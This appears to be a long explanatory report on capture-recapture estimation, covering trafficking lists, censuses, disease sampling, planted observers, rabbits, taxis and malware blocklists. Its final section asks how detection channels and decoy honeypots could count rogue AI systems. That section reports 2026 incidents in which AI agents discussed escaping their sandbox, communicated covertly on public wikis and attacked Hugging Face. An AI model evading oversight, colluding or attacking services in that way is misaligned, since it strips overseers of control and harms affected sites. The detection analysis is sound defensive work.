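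The Dutch border police list contained 1,348 people, nearly all of them on no other list. Van der Heijden and Cruyff excluded the list because many of these people had been refused entry and never reached the Netherlands. They may have been victims of trafficking, but Dutch shelters and local police had no chance of meeting them.

The British figure covers potential victims. Some had received a positive official decision, some were waiting for one, and others appeared only in intelligence that nobody had formally assessed. Sheila Bird, another participant in the discussion, notes that only 55 percent of Britain's potential victims eventually receive a positive decision. Estimating the number of confirmed victims would require different lists. Multiplying 11,313 by 0.55 would not give that number, because the original count already excluded people with negative decisions.

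Researchers who reviewed methods for the UK write in Policing Insight that the country needs a new estimate because the range of offences counted as modern slavery has widened considerably since 2015. They consider multiple-systems estimation one of the best available methods, along with combinations of sampling and carefully designed surveys. The charity Walk Free's 2018 Global Slavery Index had already given a far higher British figure, 136,000, but Whitehead and colleagues explain that it used a much broader definition, which included forced marriage, and extrapolated from international surveys.

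A survey can at least apply one definition to everyone it interviews. Syunyaev and Humphreys (2025), in *Hidden populations*, plan to compare estimation methods by pooling eight studies of human trafficking. Their statistical model separates differences between the places studied from each method's tendency to give high or low estimates. One benchmark is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which weights each person in a sample by one divided by their chance of selection. Their project overview gives no results. The comparison can show how far each method differs from the benchmark, but the benchmark will be too low if victims conceal their situation from interviewers.

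## Random samples, planted individuals and tests on known totals

The organisations that recorded trafficking victims did not design their lists for comparison, but researchers who can create one of the lists can make it independent of the others. If one list is a random sample of the target population, unequal chances of being on the other list no longer bias the estimate. Random selection also rules out referral from one list to the other, provided that nobody learns who is in the sample in time to react to it.

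### Checking a census with a second count

Statistics offices use this idea to estimate how many people a census missed. In a post-enumeration survey, interviewers return to a random sample of areas soon after the census and list the residents again, and the office matches the new list against the census. *Dual system estimation using mixed effects loglinear models* (Hammond, Smith and van der Heijden, 2025) traces the use of the two-list formula in official statistics to the 1950 US census.

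In these surveys, only the choice of areas is random. Residents who avoided the census may not open the door to the survey's interviewers either. Suppose an area has 1,000 residents, of whom 800 each have a 90 percent chance of being in the census and an 80 percent chance of being in the survey. For the other 200, the chances are 40 and 30 percent. The census lists 800 people and the survey 700, with 600 on both, and the formula gives an estimate of 933 residents. The office would conclude that the census missed 133 people, when it missed 200.

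Hammond and colleagues point out that independence can also fail because both counts collect their data in the same way. Offices often make a separate estimate for each region, but small regions have small overlaps between the counts. Hammond and colleagues pulled each region's figures towards the overall average, which made the estimates only slightly more accurate in simulations.

A census is also an unusually easy case. Hammond and colleagues chose capture probabilities of 80 and 70 percent to represent a census and its survey in their simulations, and 40 and 20 percent to represent other uses. If the lists were independent, 6 percent of people would be on neither list in the first case and 48 percent in the second.

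### Adding a random sample to existing records

Lyles, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics*, propose a similar design for tracking disease in a school, workplace or retirement community. Many residents of a retirement community might take a voluntary test, but those with symptoms are more likely to come. The staff then test a small random sample of all residents, which Lyles and colleagues call the "anchor stream".

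The order matters because residents who knew they were in the sample might skip the voluntary test. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) describes a sample drawn at the end as "agnostic" of the existing records. The design also requires that staff can link each person's results, that hardly anyone in the sample refuses, and that the tests are accurate.

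Because the staff decide what share of residents to test, they don't have to estimate that share from the overlap. If the voluntary tests find c cases, the random sample finds u more, and the sample covers a share ψ of the population, the estimated number of cases is

N̂ = c + u / ψ

In *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) used a version of this formula to estimate how many of 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta had had a recurrence. Reviewers confirmed 64 recurrences that hospitals had reported. Reviewers also read the medical records of a random sample of 200 patients and found 31 recurrences, 12 of which the hospitals had reported.

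That left 965 patients without a confirmed report. The sample included 188 of them, and 19 of those (about 10 percent) had had a recurrence. Applying the same share to all 965 gives about 97.5 unreported recurrences, and adding the 64 reported ones gives a total of 161.5.

| Method | Estimated recurrences | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital reports and sample, using the known sampling rate | 161.5 | 130–204 |
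| Random sample alone | 159.5 | 113–206 |
| Chapman's formula | 159.0 | 120–263 |

All three estimates use the same random sample, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. They differ mainly in precision. Chapman's formula does not use the known sampling rate, so its result depends heavily on the 12 patients in the overlap. The estimate from the sample alone does not use the 52 recurrences that hospitals reported among patients outside the sample.

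Combining voluntary tests with a random sample can save a lot of testing. In simulations by Lyles and colleagues with 500 residents, 50 of them infected, voluntary tests plus a 10 percent random sample gave about the same precision as a 20 percent random sample alone.

Random sampling can't correct errors in the tests. In Atlanta, reviewers had already used the hospital reports to confirm recurrences in 15 of the sampled patients, but the reviewers of the sample, following the same protocol, rejected three of these recurrences. Counting the three would raise the estimate only to about 166, but the disagreement suggests that reviewers could have made mistakes about other patients too.

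False positives matter most when cases are rare. If 20 of 1,000 people are infected and a test wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people, a random sample of 200 will include about 4 infected people and 10 false positives. Scaling those 14 positives up to the whole population gives 70 cases instead of 20. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) extends the method to tests that produce false positives. It corrects the estimate using error rates published by the manufacturer, so the estimate will be wrong if those rates are wrong.

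### The need for a complete frame

A random sample requires a sampling frame, a list or map that covers everyone in the target population. The Atlanta researchers had a registry of all 1,029 patients and needed to find out only which of them had had a recurrence. Hidden populations usually have no such registry, and *On the estimation of population size* cites the impracticality of simple random sampling in its abstract as a reason for using other methods.

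An incomplete frame can make the estimate much worse. In the earlier example of a town with 400 drug users, 100 slept on the street and 300 lived in housing. The police had recorded 80 of those on the street and 30 of those in housing. If interviewers visit a random 20 percent of homes and everyone answers truthfully, they find 60 drug users, 6 of whom are in the police file. The basic formula gives 110 × 60 / 6 = 1,100, because most people in the police file had no chance of being in the sample.

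The anchor-stream formula does better here. It adds the 110 people in the police file to the number of new people in the survey divided by 0.2, which gives 110 + 54/0.2 = 380. It misses only the 20 people on the street whom the police don't know. But if the police had recorded nobody on the street, it would have given 300 and missed all 100 people there.

A random sample can miss a rare population entirely, even with a perfect sampling frame. If one person in 1,000 belongs to the target population, a random sample of 200 will include none of them about four times out of five.

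### Planting known individuals

Another approach is to measure how good a search is by giving it something known to find. Laska and Meisner (1993), in *A plant-capture method for estimating the size of a population*, propose placing known individuals in the population and then searching it once. If R is the number of planted individuals, r the number of them that the search finds, and h the number of real members it finds, the estimated number of real members is

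Ĥ = h × R / r

For example, suppose a search finds 20 of 50 planted individuals (40 percent) and 30 real members. If it also finds 40 percent of the real members, there are 30 / 0.4 = 75 of them. Laska and Meisner also give a version that adds one to R and to r, as Chapman's correction does. This version gives about 73 here and still produces an estimate if the search finds no plants.

With these numbers, the standard error is about 17. More than half of the variance comes from having only 50 plants, and with 500 the standard error would fall to about 11. The calculation needs only one search, so the population doesn't have to stay the same between two counts. Software testers have used the same idea, adding known errors to a program to estimate how many of the original errors their tests miss.

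The method assumes that the search is as likely to find a real member as a planted one. Suppose it finds 40 percent of the plants and 30 real members, which gives an estimate of 75 real members. If the search actually found only 20 percent of the real members, there are 150 of them, twice the estimate. Adding more plants of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

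The National Academies describe a similar technique for the US border, called red teaming, in which recruits try to cross so that researchers can estimate the chance of being caught. Recruits who lack an experienced smuggler's help may be caught more often than other people crossing, which would make the estimated number of crossings too low.

### Observers among people on the street

In 1990 the US Census Bureau made its first systematic attempt to count people on the street. Its enumerators visited parks, stations and other listed sites between 2 and 4 a.m. on 21 March. *Issues in the Use of a Plant-Capture Method* (Martin, Laska and colleagues, 1997) describes an assessment of this count in parts of Chicago, Los Angeles, New York and Phoenix, and in New Orleans. Researchers placed 127 observers at a sample of the sites in New York and 60 in each of the other cities. The observers dressed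 to blend in, stayed in the open, and neither approached nor avoided the enumerators. Afterwards they reported whether anyone had interviewed or counted them.

The table covers the sites where observers saw enumerators. The lower percentage in each range includes only observers who were sure an enumerator had counted them, while the higher one also includes those who answered "maybe".

| City | Observers | Estimated share found | People in census count | Estimated number present |
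|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 13 | 21–57% | 11 | 19–51 |
| Los Angeles | 25 | 65–77% | 217 | 282–332 |
| New Orleans | 58 | 78–86% | 109 | 126–140 |
| New York | 94 | 60–74% | 1,240 | 1,683–2,067 |
| Phoenix | 26 | 78–81% | 104 | 128–134 |
| All | 216 | 65–77% | 1,681 | 2,238–2,724 |

The two totals differ by almost 500 people only because some observers didn't know whether an enumerator had counted them. Enumerators were allowed to count sleeping people without waking them, and at some sites they counted everyone by sight.

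Observers saw no enumerators at 45 of 128 sites, but the census recorded people at 16 of those. The enumerators may have come at another time, worked in another part of the site, or driven past. The table leaves out all 45 sites, which makes the count look more complete than it was, because enumerators probably never visited some of them. If only those 16 sites are left out, about half of the observers at the other sites were sure that an enumerator had interviewed or counted them.

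The observers were also distributed across the sites differently from the people they represented. Martin and colleagues classified a site as difficult if most of its observers reported a problem, such as drug dealing or a blocked view. Enumerators found an estimated 80 percent of observers at easy sites and 56 percent at difficult ones, counting only those who were sure. About a third of the observers but only 15 percent of the people in the census count were at easy sites. Dividing the whole count by the average rate of 65 percent gives about 2,600 people, while adjusting the two kinds of site separately gives about 2,900. Martin and colleagues recommend placing observers in proportion to the number of homeless people at each site.

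A more basic problem was that the observers were only at sites on the Bureau's list. Even if they had all performed their role perfectly, their reports would have contained no information about people sleeping elsewhere, for example in abandoned buildings. The Census Bureau considered it inappropriate to use the results to adjust its count.

Some American street counts still use this method. *Does demography have a role in measuring homelessness?* describes trained staff who dress and behave as if they were homeless, then report whether the count included them. The paper says the method can improve the estimated total but can't show the population's make-up by age, sex or other characteristics.

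### The 135 rabbits

Planting individuals tests how well a search finds them, but testing an estimate of the whole population requires a population of known size. The Kosovo Memory Book comes close to providing one, but researchers have to judge how complete it is. In simulations the total is certain, but the researcher must decide how the individuals behave. Two older experiments used known totals, and the researchers did not control the individuals' behaviour.

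W. R. Edwards and L. L. Eberhardt put 135 wild cottontail rabbits in a rabbit-proof enclosure, gave them four days to settle, and set live traps for 18 consecutive nights. They caught 76 different rabbits. Of these, 43 entered a trap once, 16 twice and 17 more often, up to seven times. The other 59 rabbits, or 44 percent, never entered a trap.

Chao (1987), in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture-Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*, compares estimates from several methods.

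| Method | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Schnabel | 96 | −29% |
| Schumacher–Eschmeyer | 97 | −28% |
| Geometric series, first fit | 136 | +1% |
| Geometric series, second fit | 164 | +21% |
| Jackknife, third order | 159 | +18% |
| Jackknife, interpolated | 142 | +5% |
| Chao's lower bound | 134 | −1% |

The first two methods assume that all rabbits are equally easy to catch, and both estimates are more than a quarter too low. The other methods allow for differences in how easily rabbits are caught. The geometric series, for example, assumes that the numbers of rabbits caught never, once, twice and so on fall by a constant ratio. Chao's formula gives 76 + 43² / (2 × 16), or about 134.

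These results may overstate how well the newer methods work. Edwards and Eberhardt proposed the geometric series after seeing that the usual methods gave estimates well below 135, and the later researchers also knew the true total. The estimates were also imprecise. The version of Chao's 95 percent interval that she recommends runs from 103 to 202.

*A Comparison of Some Census Techniques for the Cottontail Rabbit* reports a further test in two enclosures that researchers stocked with known numbers of rabbits. Eberhardt's method gave estimates about twice as high as those from three methods of the older kind. Its estimates tended to be too high but were consistently more accurate than the others.

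### The 420 taxis

A. D. Carothers tested capture–recapture on Edinburgh's 420 taxis, treating each sighting as a capture. In one version, observers stood at fixed points on ten days. They saw 241 different taxis, 57 percent of the total, and saw 104 of these only once. As expected, a statistical test found no sign that taxis learned to avoid observers.

The taxis were still not equally easy to see, presumably because drivers kept to different areas and hours. Carothers found that choosing random observation points for each occasion didn't solve this. A taxi that spends more time on the road is more likely to pass any observer, so random observation points don't give a random sample of taxis.

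| Method, ten days of observation | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Schnabel | 285 | −32% |
| Chao's lower bound | 322 | −23% |
| Jackknife, interpolated | 365 | −13% |

The jackknife's 95 percent interval, 325 to 406, does not include 420. Chao's formula was almost exactly right for the rabbits but nearly a quarter too low for the taxis. The Schnabel estimate was about 30 percent too low in both experiments.

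Chao also compared her formula with the jackknife on 14 smaller sets of taxi data, each from five occasions on which observers saw between 76 and 187 taxis. The jackknife's estimates averaged 285, and only one of its 14 intervals included the true number, 420. Chao's estimates averaged 399, and 13 of her 14 recommended intervals included the true number. All 14 sets come from the same taxis, so they amount to fewer than 14 separate tests.

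The estimates with better coverage were less precise. In one set, observers saw 78 taxis once and 5 twice, which gave an estimate of 691 with an interval from 323 to 1,626. The average of 399 also makes Chao's formula look more accurate than it is, because small counts tend to bias the estimate upwards, which offsets some of the formula's tendency to underestimate the total. The full ten days of data from the fixed points had less of this upward bias, and gave an estimate of only 322.

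## Malware blocklists and other populations on the internet

Carothers could check each estimate against the true number of taxis in Edinburgh, which was 420. Nobody knows the true number of machines that criminals use to attack people over the internet, but security companies and volunteers compile many incomplete lists of them, which can serve as data for capture–recapture.

A blocklist is a list of internet addresses and files that its compiler considers malicious. An entry may be an IP address (the number that identifies a connection to the internet), a domain name such as example.com, a URL (the full address of a web page) or a hash (a short code calculated from the contents of a file). A firewall or browser checks each connection against the list and refuses those that match. Many companies sell or share continuously updated lists, known as threat feeds.

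### How entries get onto a list

Some blocklist compilers run honeypots, computers set up only to attract attacks, and list the addresses the attacks come from. Others run captured malware in a sealed environment and record which servers it contacts, or collect reports from companies and users. Some merge other people's lists. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) compared 47 feeds of IP addresses, some of which were collected by unknown methods. The feeds also differed in how long they kept an entry. One kept each address for 90 days and another for 30, while others included only new sightings, so users had to decide when to stop blocking an address.

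Suppose there are 1,000 infected machines, and two lists contain 300 each, with 90 on both. A company that uses both lists blocks 510 machines, 70 percent more than with one list. The basic formula estimates the total from the overlap as 300 × 300 / 90 = 1,000, which leaves 490 machines on neither list.

Li and colleagues published the counts needed for a real calculation of this kind, although they used them only to measure coverage. They studied scanners, machines that probe large numbers of addresses for weaknesses. Their second list came from a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses that records whatever traffic arrives. They counted an address as a scanner if it contacted at least 25 telescope addresses within five minutes, in the same way each time.

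In the first three months of 2018 the telescope recorded 20,674,149 scanners. The feeds listed 425,286, of which 363,799 were also in the telescope's records. The basic formula gives

425,286 × 20,674,149 / 363,799 ≈ 24.2 million

The feeds contained less than 2 percent of the estimated total, and the telescope about 86 percent. Errors in the model are unlikely to change the estimate much because the formula adds so little to what the telescope recorded. The estimate could be too high, however, if some of the 61,487 addresses found only in the feeds were not scanners. If half of them were not, the estimate would fall to 22.4 million.

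### Phishing sites, web robots and unseen addresses

Phishing is the use of fake websites, such as copies of a bank's login page, to steal passwords. In *Fishing for phishes* (2007), Weaver and Collins applied capture–recapture to two major reports of phishing sites over 80 days. They expected two difficulties. One fraud can appear under different URLs in the two reports, because phishers break into other people's machines and vary their URLs to get past filters. Each report may also favour certain kinds of phishing.

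Weaver and Collins therefore grouped phishing attempts that behaved alike in several respects into "scams" and counted those instead of URLs. They also counted netblocks, here meaning blocks of 256 consecutive IP addresses. They estimated that the reports captured about 40 percent of the scams and 80 percent of the netblocks involved in phishing.

These percentages differ so much because a netblock counts as captured if a report includes any phishing site in it. If three unrelated scams shared a netblock and each had a 40 percent chance of being reported, the chance that at least one was reported would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent. The higher estimate is reassuring to someone who wants to block whole netblocks, but not to an investigator looking for the people behind the scams. Both estimates would be too high if the two reports drew on the same complaints.

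Sun and Giles (2010) treated websites as traps for web robots, programs that fetch pages automatically, for instance for a search engine. They reported 3,860 identifiable robot names and 780,760 IP addresses, or about 200 addresses per name, so the number of addresses is a poor estimate of the number of robots. The number of names is also an uncertain estimate, because a robot can give the name of an ordinary browser.

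Researchers have also estimated how many internet addresses are in use. By April 2013, almost 95 percent of the addresses in the older system, IPv4, had been allocated, but many organisations held addresses they did not use. Pinging every address, which means sending it a short message and waiting for a reply, gives an undercount because only a fraction of machines answer. Zander, Andrew and Armitage (2013), in *Estimating IPv4 address space usage with capture-recapture*, combined ping surveys with records of network traffic and server logs. They estimated that at least 950 to 1,090 million addresses were in use, or 36 to 41 percent of the publicly routed space. *Capturing Ghosts* (2014) developed the technique further and gave the name "ghosts" to active addresses that appear in none of the sources.

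Using different kinds of sources helps here, but it also creates dependence between the lists. A home computer behind a firewall may ignore pings but still appear in the logs of websites it visits, while a router may answer pings but never visit a website. These differences reduce the overlap and make a two-list estimate too high. This study did not need to match addresses to machines, because its target population was the addresses themselves.

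Unequal chances of capture can have a large effect on internet data too. According to *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026), Dobra and Fienberg in 2004 reanalysed an early estimate of the web's size with a model that let some pages be easier to find than others. Their estimate was about 2.5 times the original. Search engines find pages largely by following links, so they all tend to find the pages with many links and miss those with few.

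### How little the lists overlap

In *Paint it Black*, Kührer, Rossow and Holz (2014) tested 15 public blocklists and four run by antivirus companies. To get an independent sample, they ran more than 300,000 pieces of malware and noted the domains that 13 malware families used for control or for downloading more malware. They then looked up each domain in the blocklists. The table shows six of the families.

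| Malware family | Domains found | On any of 15 public lists | On any of 4 antivirus lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citadel | 225 | 89.3% | 96.0% |
| SpyEye | 145 | 57.9% | 83.4% |
| Ponyloader | 210 | 21.0% | 95.7% |
| Gamarue | 127 | 18.9% | 86.6% |
| Sality | 417 | 1.2% | 82.3% |
| Gbot | 321 | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The 15 public lists combined contained less than 20 percent of the domains for eight of the 13 malware families. They did well mainly for families that had a special list, such as the one Microsoft made for Citadel. The antivirus companies did much better, but the test probably overstates their coverage, because malware common enough to reach a university laboratory has usually reached an antivirus company as well.

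Li and colleagues found that 73 percent of the addresses in scan feeds appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88 percent for addresses that tried to guess passwords and over 97 percent for the other four categories, including botnets and spam. Data from 2016 gave much the same results.

Expensive feeds overlap no more than free ones. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, got access to two leading vendors' feeds through an author's internship at a customer. Such vendors charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, but on average they shared 2.8 percent of the IP addresses, 4.0 percent of the domains and 2.5 percent of the file hashes for those groups.

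Recent measurements vary more. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that gathers signs of attacks from social media. Over 31 days, the system collected 4,914 domains and URLs that could have been in PhishTank, a public list of phishing sites, but only 227 were. Of 787 that could have been in URLhaus, a list of sites that distribute malware, only three were. The comparison required an exact match after each URL was put in a standard form, so two URLs for the same fraud would count as different.

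*BotScan* (2026) reports much better coverage of a narrower target. It probed the internet for servers that control botnets, which are networks of infected devices such as cameras and routers, and found 183 live ones. URLhaus listed 132 of them. On VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from dozens of security companies, 144 were rated malicious by at least one company. IBM's X-Force service rated only 30 as malicious and the other 153 as benign.

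### Two explanations for a small overlap

If two lists of 1,000 addresses have only ten in common, the basic formula gives a total of 100,000. That would be right if both lists were random samples of the same population. But one list might cover phishing sites and the other might cover machines that guess passwords. If each list were nearly complete and ten machines did both, the total would be about 2,000. The three counts are the same in both cases, which is the problem we saw with the charity and the labour inspectors.

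*Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) contains a clear case of the second kind. The study compared a week of domain look-ups by users of a research and education network with three blocklists. None of the domains that users looked up was on both the phishing and scam list and the malware list. The basic formula would give an infinite total, but the two lists are supposed to contain different things.

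Bouwman and colleagues also compared four free lists of IP addresses from October 2018. The next table applies the basic formula to three of them. The overlaps are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Pair of lists | Sizes | On both | Total from the basic formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlienVault, CINSscore | 59,290 and 55,906 | 46,300 | 72,000 |
| CINSscore, Blocklist.de | 55,906 and 121,540 | 2,300 | 2.9 million |
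| AlienVault, Blocklist.de | 59,290 and 121,540 | 2,200 | 3.3 million |

The first total cannot be a count of all malicious addresses, since the four free lists together contained about 188,000. Bouwman and colleagues attribute the large overlap to having picked lists whose entries other compilers often reuse. The two larger totals agree quite well, but they are not independent evidence, because AlienVault and CINSscore contain mostly the same addresses. Blocklist.de may simply collect a different kind of attack.

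Comparing lists with the same stated purpose removes some of this doubt. Li and colleagues sorted the feeds into categories before comparing them, and Bouwman and colleagues compared entries for the same groups of attackers. Both still found small overlaps. However, vendors with the same purpose can have customers in different countries and industries, and each will mostly find attacks on its own customers.

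An outside measurement is more informative. For scanners, the telescope confirmed that the hidden population was enormous. For the Gbot family, the antivirus lists contained all 321 domains and the public lists contained none, so a small overlap between the two kinds of list would have meant only that the public list had poor coverage.

### How the assumptions fail

The next table uses the 1,000 infected machines again, with one thing changed at a time. Where the order of the lists matters, list B is the later one.

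| What happens | List A | List B | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 300 | 300 | 90 | 1,000 |
| B's compiler copies 60 further entries from A | 300 | 360 | 150 | 720 |
| Half the machines are very active (55% chance of listing) and half are quiet (5%) | 300 | 300 | 153 | 590 |
| Owners clean half the machines before B begins, and as many others become infected | 300 | 300 | 45 | 2,000 |
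| A also contains 300 entries for machines cleaned long ago | 600 | 300 | 90 | 2,000 |
| Each machine uses three addresses, and each list records one of them at random | 300 | 300 | 30 | 3,000 |
| Every two machines share an address | 255 | 255 | 130 | 500 |
| Half the machines on A change address before B begins | 300 | 300 | 45 | 2,000 |

Copying between lists makes the estimate too low, and it is often hard to prove. Kührer and colleagues report that one public list, UrlBlacklist, openly combines user reports with other lists. Li and colleagues looked for hidden copying by checking which feed listed a shared address first. In one pair, 93 percent of the smaller feed was also in the larger one, which had listed 88 percent of the shared addresses first. The smaller feed's compiler may have copied them, or the larger feed may just be faster. Li and colleagues saw no clear pattern across all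 the pairs they compared, but they note that this doesn't rule out copying.

Estimates are better when companies refuse to share their lists, although the refusal harms everyone else. Banks hire "take-down" companies to get fake bank websites removed, and these companies do not share their data with one another, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*. In Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, Moore describes comparing the lists of two large take-down companies and finding that more than a third of the pages impersonating banks were unknown to the company responsible for removing them.

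Unequal activity also makes the estimate too low, as in the town where some drug users slept on the street. The feeds that Li and colleagues studied covered busy scanners better than quiet ones. They listed about 10 percent of the scanners that had probed more than 10,000 telescope addresses in a day.

Malicious sites and machines turn over far faster than most animal populations. Take-down companies say they remove phishing sites within hours, and Light Blue Touchpaper reports an average lifetime of a few days. Bouwman and colleagues found that when both vendors they studied listed the same item, the second listed it more than a month after the first on average. Many machines must disappear before the compiler of a second list could find them, which reduces the overlap between lists and raises the population estimate. A missing machine may also come back. The servers in *BotScan* answered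 some probes and not others, so one failed probe doesn't show that a server has gone.

Dead entries raise the estimate if they are on only one of the lists. On more than half of the lists that Kührer and colleagues examined, 40 to 85 percent of the domains were no longer registered. On the Citadel list, 70 percent of the domains led to sinkholes, which are servers that security organisations run to intercept traffic from infected machines. If both lists keep their dead entries, the formula estimates something closer to the number of domains that were ever malicious. The analyst has to choose how old an entry may be. Li and colleagues allowed 30 days for feeds without expiry dates, while Bouwman and colleagues allowed 360 days to get the highest overlap they reasonably could.

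### Addresses are not machines

A person's name is usually spelled similarly on two lists of war dead, but one infected machine can be on two blocklists under addresses that have nothing in common, because many internet providers change a customer's address from time to time. The estimate of 3,000 in the table would be correct as a number of addresses, but three times too high as a number of machines.

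URLs are a worse unit to count, because attackers can create them for free. The DNS Research Federation notes that one phishing attack may use a single URL or many millions of random ones, all leading to the same website. If each victim receives a different URL, two lists that both contain the attack will have no URLs in common, and the formula gives infinity.

Analysts therefore group URLs into attacks, as Weaver and Collins did with scams. One rule in the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Terminology* treats URLs as one attack if they share a host name and target and were reported within seven days of each other. With such rules, the Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026) groups 7,332,093 reports from May 2025 to April 2026 into 4,251,720 attacks. A looser rule would find more overlap between lists and so give a lower estimate.

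Files raise the same difficulty. Kührer and colleagues explain that criminals alter their malware automatically, which creates tens of thousands of new files a day from a much smaller number of real variants. Each altered file has its own hash. In the largest hash feed that Li and colleagues studied, more than 99.99 percent of 944,257 hashes were in no other feed. Because one variant can produce many hashes, this small overlap is weak evidence that many malware programs remain undiscovered.

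Sharing has the opposite effect, because all the computers in an office may use one public address, and counting addresses then undercounts machines. Content delivery networks, which store and deliver pages for hundreds of thousands of websites, also cause false matches. One malware feed in the study by Li and colleagues contained 3,489 addresses that belong to such networks. If two compilers list the same address because of different malicious websites, those websites look like a single individual on both lists.

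### Operators who react

Criminals can also look up their own addresses on a public blocklist and move when they find them. Vendors of paid lists vet their customers partly to prevent this. Bouwman and colleagues quote Vincenzo Iozzo of the security company CrowdStrike, who said that an attacker detected on one machine has to scrap all of their "offensive infrastructure". When operators do this, fewer of their machines appear on a second list under the same address, so the estimate is too high, as it is when trout avoid the net after their first capture.

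Some malware constantly changes the domain names it uses. A domain generation algorithm produces a long series of names, and the operator needs to register only a few of them. Researchers who work out the algorithm can list the names in advance. When Kührer and colleagues checked Virustracker, a list made up largely of such names, 85 percent of its entries were unregistered. Two compilers who run the same algorithm will produce almost identical lists, and the basic capture–recapture formula will then give the number of names they calculated, however few servers are behind them.

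Copying between lists can hide the effect of changed addresses, just as false matches can offset missed ones. If half the machines on list A change address and B's compiler then copies 64 entries from A, the estimate is again about 1,000, the true number of machines.

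## Whether detection channels could count rogue AI systems

Rogue AI systems could be even harder to count than the machines on malware blocklists. Like those machines, each could change addresses and leave many traces, but it might also copy itself during the count. Anyone estimating their number would first have to decide what counts as one system.

### What counts as one AI system

An AI model is a large file of numbers that a computer can store without running. Each run of the model is an instance. People usually call an instance an agent if it carries out a task in many steps, for example by searching the web. Instances may use accounts to rent machines or log in to websites, and several may work together in a group that news reports often call a swarm.

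Suppose one group keeps a model on 20 machines, runs ten instances on each and pays through five accounts. An investigator could report 20 stored copies, 200 instances, five accounts or one group, and all four numbers would be correct. The number of instances measures how much work the group can do. Someone trying to get rid of the group would care more about the stored copies, because one surviving file is enough to start again. The number of groups is the number of separate cases to investigate.

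Incidents in 2026 show how far such counts can differ. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that AI agents posted 18,000 messages on a German-language wiki under 3,700 self-chosen names. The number of agents could be lower or higher than 3,700, depending on how many used several names and how many shared one. In a separate incident, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found roughly 1,200 agents using one message board. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, according to the timeline in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. That incident could count as 1,200 systems, 700 systems or one.

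Capture–recapture works only if individuals last long enough to appear on two lists and an analyst can recognise them on both. An AI instance may run for only a few minutes, so groups of instances are a more practical unit. But large groups are easier to find than small ones. Suppose there are 100 groups, of which 50 have 100 instances each and 50 have only one, and each list has a 2 percent chance of recording any given instance. A list then includes a large group 87 percent of the time and a lone instance 2 percent of the time. On average, each of two such lists would include 44.4 groups, with 37.6 on both, and the basic formula would give an estimate of about 52 groups instead of 100.

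### What each channel could list

A detection channel is any source that can produce a list of suspected rogue AI systems. The table gives four possible ones.

| Channel | What it could list | Details for matching | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing providers' records | Customer accounts, rented machines, stored model files | Account number, internet address, hash of the file | Systems on private or hijacked machines |
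| Payment records | Payers and payees | Card, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet | Systems that pay nothing or use someone else's account |
| Abuse reports | Incidents that someone noticed | Internet address, time, text of a message | Activity that bothers nobody |
| Decoy services | Visits and purchases | Internet address, time, behaviour | Systems that don't need the service or recognise the trap |

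The essay *We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots* proposes decoys that would be valuable to a rogue agent but nearly useless to people and businesses. It recommends setting them up while few rogue agents exist, to learn how much other activity they attract. That baseline would be important because several of the suggested decoys, such as computing power sold without identity checks, would also appeal to human criminals.

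False entries can greatly inflate an estimate. Suppose two channels list 100 suspects each, but only 50 on each list are rogue AI systems, and 25 of these are on both. The correct estimate is 50 × 50 / 25 = 100. If no false entry is on both lists, an analyst who can't remove the false entries gets 100 × 100 / 25 = 400.

Authorised AI systems would be difficult to exclude from a count of rogue ones, because a system's activity may not show whether a responsible operator controls it. A company's authorised agent and a rogue one might rent the same kind of machine and send the same requests.

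Some records would also be easier to match than others. Providers and payment companies could match their records through the customer's account. Abuse reports typically give an internet address and a time, as do decoy records, and the provider could use these to find the account that was using the address. But if a group visits a decoy from one address and causes an abuse report from another, connecting the two may require the provider's records. Decoy records and abuse reports would then seldom be matched for groups without an account at a cooperating provider.

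This could make a three-list estimate far too high. If providers are list 1, abuse reports list 2 and decoys list 3, few groups would be recorded with the history 011 (missing from list 1 but on the other two), however many truly had it. The standard formula divides by that count, so too small a count would inflate the estimate, and a count of zero would make it infinite.

None of these channels would normally count instances. A payment shows that an account rented a machine, but not how many instances ran on it. At most, all four channels could count accounts, or groups if investigators can tell which accounts belong together.

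### The searches of September 2026

In September 2026, several teams searched the web for traces of AI agents and published different counts. On 4 September, Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues had reported about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a nearly abandoned German-language wiki. The agents identified themselves as belonging to OpenAI and were exchanging answers to a timed research task.

The researchers started without knowing what they would find. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how they asked a language model which kinds of website software might contain messages from agents, then asked for examples of each kind. The suggestions included an old wiki program. Because the search depended on the type of website, it could in principle have found agents of any origin.

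Later searches mostly looked for agents like those already found. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that within hours Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany and a member of the volunteer group Swarmchasers, had given the published data to an AI agent and told it to look for the same fingerprints elsewhere. These included the agents' odd names and repeated phrases.

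Five days after the first report, Reuters described the findings of six sets of investigators. According to Satter and Seetharaman in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, many of them had matched text from the German wiki to identical text on other sites. Others had compared usernames or looked for the same obscure research questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa.

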